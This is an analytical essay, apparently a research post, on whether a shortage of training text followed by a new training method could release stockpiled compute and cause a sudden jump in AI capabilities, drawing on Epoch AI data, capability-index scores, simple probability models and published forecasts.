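OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the clearest case of a company choosing not to increase training compute. It probably used less than GPT-4.5, whereas a new generation usually used a hundred times more than the previous one. Epoch AI attributes this to better returns from RL and other post-training. In a rough illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with the new techniques could match a model with $200 million of pretraining.

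OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the training material to do so at that scale, while Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development was still projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Other companies' leading models followed the same pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. If their compute had grown fivefold a year, like that of the largest runs, they would have used about 56 times as much by the end of that period. The largest runs also did not reliably produce the best models. In a later table, Epoch AI lists speculative estimates of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for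 GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scores three points lower on the ECI.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This seventeenfold growth far outpaced the growth of the training runs behind the best models. The gap is the closest thing to an overhang in this period, and in September 2025 Epoch AI warned that the growth of training runs could "come back with a vengeance".

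Some of the added compute went into making training material, but nobody outside the companies knows how much. Transformer reported a guess of 20%, which would have been about $3 billion of the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that an imagined leading company will also use 20% of its compute for synthetic data.

Rewriting web pages can hardly account for that much compute. In an example from Tramel, generating 1.9 trillion tokens with a 12-billion-parameter model takes 15% as much compute as training an 8-billion-parameter model on a collection of 6.3 trillion. If the model being trained had 100 billion parameters, generating the same text would add only about 1%. If the 20% guess is right, most of that compute probably goes into material that takes more compute to produce, such as worked solutions by large models and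 attempts at tasks.

By 2026 there was little sign that chips lacked good uses. In May, Epoch AI reported that supply was tight and that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, and it needed chips to serve its customers.

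Chips can be busy and still count as idle compute in the scenario's sense, so rising rental prices are stronger evidence against idle compute than heavy use is. A company whose chips add little to its own training can rent them to someone who values them more. For example, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, for up to $15 billion a year. This rental market makes it hard for a large stock of idle chips to build up, and a company that later found a breakthrough would have to outbid other users.

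### What became of pretraining

ECI scores give some support to Vinyals, who said there were "No walls in sight!" after the step from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3.0 in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored 10 points more than the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had scored 8.7 points more than Gemini 2.0 Pro. The step from Gemini 1.0 Pro to Gemini 1.5 Pro was even larger, but the older scores are also much more uncertain.

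These scores are for finished models, so they can't show how much of the gain came from pretraining. Google could have improved its RL or its training text, or had the model reason longer before it answers. Google has published no loss curves or training budgets that would let outsiders separate these causes.

Compute is easier to estimate for open models. Epoch AI estimates 3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, and 9.7 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026. Compute therefore grew about 2.4-fold a year, well below the fourfold trend but still substantial. DeepSeek has fewer chips than its American rivals, so its slower growth may reflect a shortage of chips more than a shortage of text.

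Epoch AI argues that better data is the most likely reason models kept improving while training compute grew so little. If so, companies were already getting around the limits of raw web text by selecting, rewriting and generating training data, and each new model benefited.

### Whether progress jumped

The ECI is the most convenient measure for this question because it covers models that never took the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind it, which links easy and hard benchmarks through the models that took both. Epoch AI uses the same idea in a related index of mathematical ability, where the chance that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly is

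1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The constant a sets how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker models. A model correctly answers half of the questions whose difficulty matches its ability. The fit estimates all abilities and difficulties together, without using release dates. To fix the scale, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024, a gain of 3.3 points a year. Six months later, o1 scored 142.3. At the earlier rate, that 12.3-point gain would have taken 3.7 years. Scores rose another 19 points over the next 16 months, or about 14 a year, with GPT-5.5 Pro reaching 161.3 in April 2026.

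The finding that nearly four years of progress arrived in six months, much like the release in the scenario, depends heavily on the baseline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not hold the record in June 2024, because Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had scored 132.3 a month earlier. The baseline also begins at GPT-4, which scored 7.2 points higher than GPT-3.5. No other model then beat GPT-4 for about a year, the longest lead in the index's history. The baseline therefore leaves out a large step and includes the long pause after it.

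The table repeats the calculation with other baselines. The last column subtracts the time that passed before o1 appeared, as AI Impacts does when measuring discontinuities.

| Baseline | Earlier rate, points a year | Rise to o1 | Years of earlier progress | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | 12.3 points | 3.7 | 3.2 years |
| GPT-4 to Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.5 | 10.0 points | 1.8 | 1.3 years |
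| GPT-3.5 to Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.2 | 10.0 points | 1.6 | 1.0 years |
| Epoch AI's trend before April 2024, to Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 10.0 points | 1.2 | 0.7 years |

The longer baselines are more representative, so a jump of about one year is more believable than a jump of three years. None of these figures comes close to AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

Another way to estimate the gain from reasoning training is to compare models from the same time. In December 2024, o1 was 8.2 points ahead of the best model without reasoning training. Such models gained 5.8 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, so the lead was equal to about 17 months of progress. This agrees fairly well with the estimate that reasoning was equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, or 20 months of compute growth.

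The old scores are also very uncertain. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's score between 114.6 and 132.7. At the low end, progress up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have been 12 points a year, so o1's 12.3-point gain would equal about one year of progress. At the high end, GPT-4 would have been better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leaving no earlier progress to compare with o1's gain. Two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart differ by four points, which is nearly the whole gain used to calculate the 3.7-year figure.

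Epoch AI also re-estimates every score when it adds new results. Between two editions of its table, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose by 2.5 points and Gemini 3 Flash's fell by 2.2. Changes of that size would leave most of o1's lead intact, but they could shift the 4.2-point baseline by more than half.

RL can explain the continued fast progress better than it can explain the start of the acceleration. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. April was five months before the preview of o1, so the acceleration began with models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro that had no reasoning training of this kind. Even the step to o1 came in stages, since the September preview scored only three points more than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

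The choice of benchmarks also matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures by fitting each curve to early results and checking how well it predicted later ones. On three of the measures (the ECI, an index of mathematics tests, and METR's time horizons), two straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

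The fourth measure, based on a programming benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and no outside tools, conditions that RL training has not focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect.

All three measures that accelerated concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In an earlier comparison, Epoch AI found essentially no benefit from reasoning on about a tenth of benchmarks. Reasoning models did little better than non-reasoning models at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction, so a measure based on the quality of short stories would have shown hardly any jump in late 2024.

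METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, instead measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. Epoch AI estimates that growth in this horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, so a horizon that had been doubling every seven months would now double every five. Six months at the faster rate bring as much progress as 8.4 months at the old one. That gain of less than three months is much smaller than the effect in the ECI.

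The estimates differ partly because the 40% figure compares the record before and after a date, while the two- to threefold figure compares reasoning models with other models. Epoch AI adds that several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the exact rate is unknown. The ECI and METR's measure are also not fully independent, because both weight programming heavily.

Progress had not slowed by April 2026, though Epoch AI had thought it might once RL caught up with the rest of training. The record score rose by 12 points a year from o1 to GPT-5 and by 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro.

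### Which links of the scenario occurred

Human text did not run out. People inside AI companies complained in 2024 about a lack of good text, but developers of open models later assembled larger training sets that were still far smaller than the estimated stock of human text.

Adding pretraining compute improved models less than companies had hoped, at least at OpenAI. But GPT-4.5 was still somewhat better than earlier models of its kind, and training runs grew slowly afterwards mainly because companies had found a better use for the money.

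The scenario was most clearly wrong in assuming that a substitute for training text would arrive late. OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023, and it released the first one before the public heard about Orion's problems. No company spent years with a growing stock of chips and nothing useful to train on them. People who expect gradual progress would predict this.

RL absorbed compute quickly without depending on idle chips. It could grow tenfold in four months because it started so small. A $1 million RL stage is 0.02% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute, so a thousandfold expansion would have taken a fifth of that budget. A company could free up the chips by postponing some experiments. A new method can spread through a company's hardware within a year, without a stall beforehand, if it is cheap at first and improves with more compute.

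The gap between OpenAI's computing capacity and the size of its training runs widened for two years, as it would in the scenario, but it is harder to classify because customers and researchers were using the chips. OpenAI could have moved those chips to a much larger training run only by giving up revenue or experiments, and by 2026 chips had become more expensive to replace.

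## How large, how sudden and how likely a release would be

In 2024, a partial substitute for human text arrived before companies had built up idle chips, so that year gives no measurement of a release after a long shortage. A simple model can illustrate what the size of such a release would depend on, but it is not a forecast.

### What sets the size

Suppose the compute a company could use for one training run grows g-fold a year, a data wall lasts T years, and the method that ends it needs p times as much compute as human text for the same result. When the method arrives, the company can train a model worth

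release = g^T / p

times the compute of its last successful one. At fourfold annual growth, the recent rate for pretraining, a two-year wall leads to a 16-fold release if p is 1. With the sceptical commenter's lower guess of p = 5, the release is only 3.2-fold. A hundredfold release, about the step in compute from one early GPT generation to the next, takes a wall of 3.3 years, or 4.5 years if p is 5.

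The compute formula of Roberts and colleagues suggests a plausible range for p. If a model rewrites all the training text for a successor of its own size, total compute rises from 6ND to 10ND, so p is about 1.7 even if rewritten tokens are as useful for training as human-written ones. If the developer filters strictly and keeps only one rewrite in six, the total is 30ND and p is 5, again assuming equally useful tokens.

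The formula covers only chips, but models also improve because researchers find more efficient training methods. Epoch AI estimates that these methods make training three times as efficient each year. Compute grows fourfold a year, so effective compute grows twelvefold. If a wall blocked only the growth from chips, models would keep improving at 44% of their earlier pace, and a 16-fold release would equal 1.1 years of earlier progress instead of two. However, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from better data. In that case a wall would slow both kinds of growth, and the release would equal closer to two years of progress. The calculations that follow leave out efficiency gains, so they may overstate the jump.

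### How long the wait might last

The length of the wall depends on how quickly someone finds a substitute. The simplest assumption is a constant rate of discovery, h per year, however long researchers have already been looking. The chance that the wait exceeds T years is then e^(−hT). A release larger than x requires a wait longer than ln(px)/ln g, so

P(release > x) = (px)^(−h/ln g)

whenever px is more than 1. The table uses fourfold growth in compute.

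| Discovery rate h | Median wait | Penalty p | Chance of more than 10-fold | Chance of more than 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 a year | 12 months | 1 | 31% | 10% |
| 0.7 a year | 12 months | 5 | 14% | 4% |
| 2 a year | 4 months | 1 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 2 a year | 4 months | 5 | 0.4% | 0.01% |

Competition between laboratories raises h. If five laboratories each have a rate of 0.14 a year, the median time to a discovery is five years for any one of them, but one year for the first among the five. Fourteen such laboratories would have a combined rate of about 2 a year. In practice the rates don't add up fully, because researchers read the same papers and try similar ideas.

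A shortage would probably also raise h by drawing researchers to the problem and freeing chips for more and larger experiments. Both effects get stronger as the shortage continues, so very long waits are less likely than the formula gives.

Uncertainty about h has the opposite effect. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy, with h at 2, or hard, with h at 0.2. Using the average rate of 1.1 in the formula gives a 3% chance of a release above 100-fold. The correct figure is 26%, because the chance is 51% if the problem is hard. Most of the risk of a very large release therefore comes from the possibility that the problem is much harder than people think. If two years passed without a discovery, the probability that the problem was hard would rise from 50% to 97%, and the median further wait would be three and a half years.

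The arrival of reasoning models is some evidence that a breakthrough is easy to find. If h, the yearly rate of discovery, is 2, researchers have a 63% chance of finding a method within six months, compared with 10% if h is 0.2. If the two values started out equally likely, finding a method within six months would make the higher one nearly seven times as likely as the lower. But RL on checkable answers solved only part of the problem, and a substitute for text may be harder to find in fields where nobody can check answers automatically.

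### Slower chip purchases and early weak methods

Slower growth in compute shrinks a release because each year of waiting adds less capacity. A release of a given size also takes longer to build up, which gives someone more time to find a method before it reaches that size. The effect is large when h is 0.7 and there is no penalty.

| Annual growth in usable compute | Wait needed for a 100-fold release | Chance of more than 100-fold |
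|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.3 years | 10% |
| 2.9-fold | 4.4 years | 5% |
| 2.5-fold | 5.0 years | 3% |
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 years | 0.04% |

The second row shows what happens if training runs stop getting longer. Epoch AI found that the duration of frontier runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and expects it to reach a practical limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Without longer runs, fourfold annual growth falls to about 2.9-fold, unless companies add chips faster to compensate. Runs could reach this limit shortly before training text becomes scarce.

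Companies may also become more careful with money. According to Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei explained Anthropic's relatively modest spending on data centres by saying that even a slight miscalculation could sink the company, even though he was confident that a very powerful system was achievable soon. A company whose latest training runs had disappointed would have more reason to be cautious, but the largest technology companies could survive mistakes that would bankrupt Anthropic.

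An early, weak method limits the size of the release. If that method needs w times as much compute as human text, the overhang stops growing once capacity has grown w-fold. A better method that needs only p times as much compute as human text can then release at most a factor of w/p, however long ago text ran short.

If a weak method has a penalty of w = 5, a later method with no penalty would bring at most a fivefold release, and at w = 100 the limit would be 100-fold. If w is anywhere in the commenter's guessed range of 5 to 100, the largest releases are therefore impossible unless the later method is better than human text. This limit holds only if the weak method's penalty stays the same at larger scales. It also applies to each field separately, so a method that works only in mathematics would not reduce an overhang in law or management.

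### From a discovery to a frontier model

A discovery doesn't turn into a better product at once. The company has to test the method, produce the training material, run the training and check the result. If this takes τ years, capacity keeps growing in the meantime, and the average pace of progress during the release, as a multiple of the pace before the wall, is

1 + (T − ln p/ln g)/τ

The table gives this multiple for fourfold growth in compute.

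| Wall | Penalty p | Delay of 6 months | Delay of 1 year | Delay of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 years | 5 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 3.3 years | 1 | 7.6 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| 3.3 years | 5 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 2.1 |

With a delay of two years, even a hundredfold release would mean progress at less than three times the old pace. The pace therefore depends heavily on how long each step takes.

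The company would first run small trials, and how long these take depends on whether a gain in a small model carries over to a large one. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI, divided past improvements into those that help at every scale and those that need a lot of compute before they help much. Josephson and his colleagues tested several of these improvements on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three techniques of the first kind together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, cut training compute by essentially nothing at that size, although developers later relied on it in large models. Josephson estimates that the transformer cuts compute 10- to 50-fold, but only at large scale.

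By his estimate, improvements that need scale account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain. That figure depends almost entirely on the transformer and its variants. The experiments used a single small model, left out reinforcement learning and kept the training data fixed, so they can't show how a new source of data would behave. Tom Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithms kept improving as fewer research groups could afford frontier-sized training runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which may be enough to reveal the important gains.

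If small trials show a method's value, a company can commit its chips within weeks or months. Rewriting seems to be such a method, since Roberts and colleagues could forecast its benefit at 33 times the compute. But researchers are also likely to find such a method early, before many chips have built up. If a method looks useless in small trials, researchers may overlook it for years, which allows a large overhang. The company that recognises its value would then scale it up more slowly, through several increasingly large test runs, because small ones would give little assurance.

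The second part of the time goes to generating the training text. When a model rewrites text for a successor of its own size, generating the text takes two-thirds as much compute as training on it. If the company uses the same chips first to generate the text and then to train, generation takes 40% of the total time. Roberts and colleagues assume that generation uses chips as efficiently as training, which they say often holds for large batches and short passages. Generating long worked solutions would take longer, and RL on 12-hour tasks could take more than a year.

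The training run itself would probably last a few months. Runs longer than about nine months are usually a mistake, according to Epoch AI, because chips and methods improve so fast that a developer does better to start later. The figure follows from a short calculation. A developer who wants a model by a certain date and starts L years earlier gets L years of computing, but with chips and methods that are worse by a factor e^(−rL). The product

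L × e^(−rL)

is largest when L = 1/r. Methods improve threefold a year and chips become 1.35 times as cost-effective, so r = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40 and L is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's own interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months. If a breakthrough led to a burst of further discoveries and methods improved tenfold a year, the best length would fall to 4.6 months.

A company that rushes its first training run would also get a smaller improvement from it, because a three-month run uses a third of the compute of a nine-month run on the same chips. The company would probably launch an early model from a short run and follow it with larger ones, so people would see several steps instead of one.

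The first large model might appear about six months after the discovery if trials are fast, data generation overlaps with training, and testing is brief. A year or 18 months seems more realistic for a method that needs trials at several scales. These figures are rough assumptions, but even 18 months is shorter than the walls in the table.

AI systems may do much of the research by the time text runs short, and they might be slow to build on a breakthrough at first. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of explanations and programs that use it. A new method would have no such literature, so models might be worse at working with it than with the old one until someone produced enough examples. Forethought calls this AI-specific handicap a "paradigm tax". Human researchers could still do some of the follow-up work in the meantime.

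Rivals would start copying as soon as they understood the method. DeepSeek released R1 four months after the preview of o1. If rivals copied a breakthrough as quickly, several companies would put their waiting chips to use within the same year, and the discoverer would have only a short lead. Copying alone wouldn't raise the best model's score, but any one company would find it harder to slow the release. Secrecy can delay copying. In a July 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Amodei twice declined to explain why Claude was so good at programming.

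### How rare large jumps have been

Past technological trends provide a base rate, although for a different kind of event. AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology and found at least one jump of more than ten years' progress in 20 of them. In 12 of the 38 (32%), it found a clear jump of more than a century's progress. The average trend had 0.001 of these larger jumps a year, which would mean about a 1% chance in a given decade. These frequencies are a loose upper limit because the researchers looked for abrupt cases.

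The rate also depends on what people measure. Large jumps appeared in 11 of 16 trends for a single feature of a product, such as the height of buildings, but in none of the six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job. Nuclear weapons brought a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive, while penicillin did not cause even a ten-year jump in the decline of American deaths from syphilis. A broad index of AI ability is more like a measure of how well a product does its job than a measure of a single feature.

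Two of the trends concern AI. The rating of the best chess program had no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that started the rush into neural networks, did not produce a ten-year jump in the error rate on its main test either. However, only two earlier years of results were available for comparison.

A release from a data wall would almost never count as a jump by this standard, because fully catching up with the old trend counts as zero years ahead. To put AI ten years ahead, the new method would have to be 4^10, or about a million, times as efficient as training on human text. A forum commenter reached a similar conclusion about a secret government project costing $1 trillion when the largest known projects cost $100 million. That ten-thousandfold lead would have amounted to slightly less than four years of growth at the rate of the time.

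The low base rate is therefore good evidence against a leap far beyond the old trend. It is only weak evidence against a fast catch-up, because AI Impacts did not count how often a technology stood still for three years and then recovered in one. Its records include inventions that changed the pace of progress. After the superconductor YBCO appeared in 1987, the highest temperature at which any material superconducts rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. A new training method could also cause a modest jump and then a much steeper trend, which a model of idle chips alone would not capture.

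### Published probabilities and dates

Forecasters have given more attention to the shortage than to what might follow it. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock of public text between 2026 and 2032, but whether progress would then slow is a separate question.

The 20% estimate from the 2022 poll at Epoch AI is more relevant, since it concerned a slowdown in the growth of training runs. It was the geometric mean of several staff members' answers, which gives low answers more weight than an ordinary average does. For example, answers of 5% and 80% have an ordinary average of 42.5% but a geometric mean of 20%. The estimate also predates reasoning models.

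In 2023 Amodei told Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, that a simple calculation made a shortage look near, but added, "My guess is that this will not be a blocker." He thought that having to rely on RL would slow progress somewhat, because someone has to design the objective, which isn't necessary for next-token prediction. That year he also estimated a 10% chance that data would halt scaling.

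In the July 2025 interview, he put the chance that models would stop improving within two years at "maybe 20 or 25%". He listed data, compute and causes that nobody understands as possible reasons, so his figure for data alone must have been lower. Nine months into that period, the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was still rising quickly.

Dario Amodei was more confident in February 2026, when he discussed scaling and RL on the Dwarkesh Podcast. According to a summary by the blog gu-log (2026), he gave a 90% chance that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He split the remaining 10% about evenly between disasters, such as an invasion of Taiwan, and the possibility that developers can't fully solve tasks whose results nobody can verify. He had a hunch that AI had a 50% chance of reaching that level within one to three years. That timeline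 would leave little time for a wall long enough to produce a hundredfold release, since one that began in 2028 would last until 2031. Amodei's company sells the systems he is forecasting, but he has also repeatedly warned about their dangers.

Forethought gives no probability but agrees that data is unlikely to stop progress. Its September 2026 essay describes 2025 as a year when a lack of good internet text held models back but RL kept up the overall pace. Forethought expects later data problems to slow AI research by AI systems without ending its acceleration. It also expects that once those systems find a learning method as efficient as the human one, a company could gather the material needed to learn most jobs in a few months. Capabilities could therefore rise quickly even if a data shortage had not stalled progress first.

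Christiano's one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff covers every cause, so it is not an estimate for this scenario. None of these forecasters gave a probability that companies would keep buying chips through a stall, that a substitute for training text would arrive late, or that it would put the chips to use within a year.

### Combining the estimates

Any overall probability therefore needs assumptions for the missing links. The table gives one set for each of the three views. A wall means a text shortage that nearly stops progress at the frontier, and a substitute counts only if it arrives within ten years. The gradual view uses a wall probability near the published estimates. The other values were chosen to represent the arguments for each view, and no forecaster has endorsed them.

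| Input | Sudden jump | Gradual progress | Long stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wall | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Chance that usable compute keeps quadrupling during it | 70% | 70% | 20% |
| Discovery rate h | 0.5 a year | 2 a year | 0.1 a year |
| Compute penalty p | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Chance that the wait allows a 10-fold release and ends within ten years | 43% | 0.4% | 48% |
| Chance that the method works broadly and absorbs the chips within a year | 60% | 60% | 30% |
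| **Overall chance of a 10-fold release** | **11%** | **0.03%** | **2%** |
| **Overall chance of a 100-fold release** | **5%** | **0.001%** | **1%** |

The assumptions most favourable to a sudden jump give only about a one in nine chance of a tenfold release, because every condition has to be met. Weighting the three views equally gives about 4%, nearly all of it from the first column.

The discovery rate affects the result most. Raising it from 0.5 to 2 in the first column, with the other inputs unchanged, lowers the chance of a tenfold release from 11% to 0.9%. Using the gradual view's probability of a wall instead lowers the chance to 4%, using that view's compute penalty lowers it to 6%, and using the long-stall view's doubts about chip purchases lowers it to 3%. In the gradual column, lowering the discovery rate to 0.5 raises the chance almost seventyfold, to 2%.

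Once discovery is slow enough, slowing it further makes little difference. Cutting the rate from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the first column's result only from 11% to 12%, because some of the extra waits last more than ten years. When discovery is that slow, the result depends mainly on whether companies keep buying chips. This is why the probability is low under the long-stall view, despite the long expected wait.

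Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the links are independent, but they affect one another. A large release requires both a long wait and continued expansion, and these tend to conflict because companies are more likely to stop expanding during a long wait. However, a method that works in many fields would promise more revenue, which could persuade companies to switch their chips to it faster. The first effect probably matters more for a hundredfold release, which would require investors to pay for more than three years of rapid expansion without seeing much improvement in the models.
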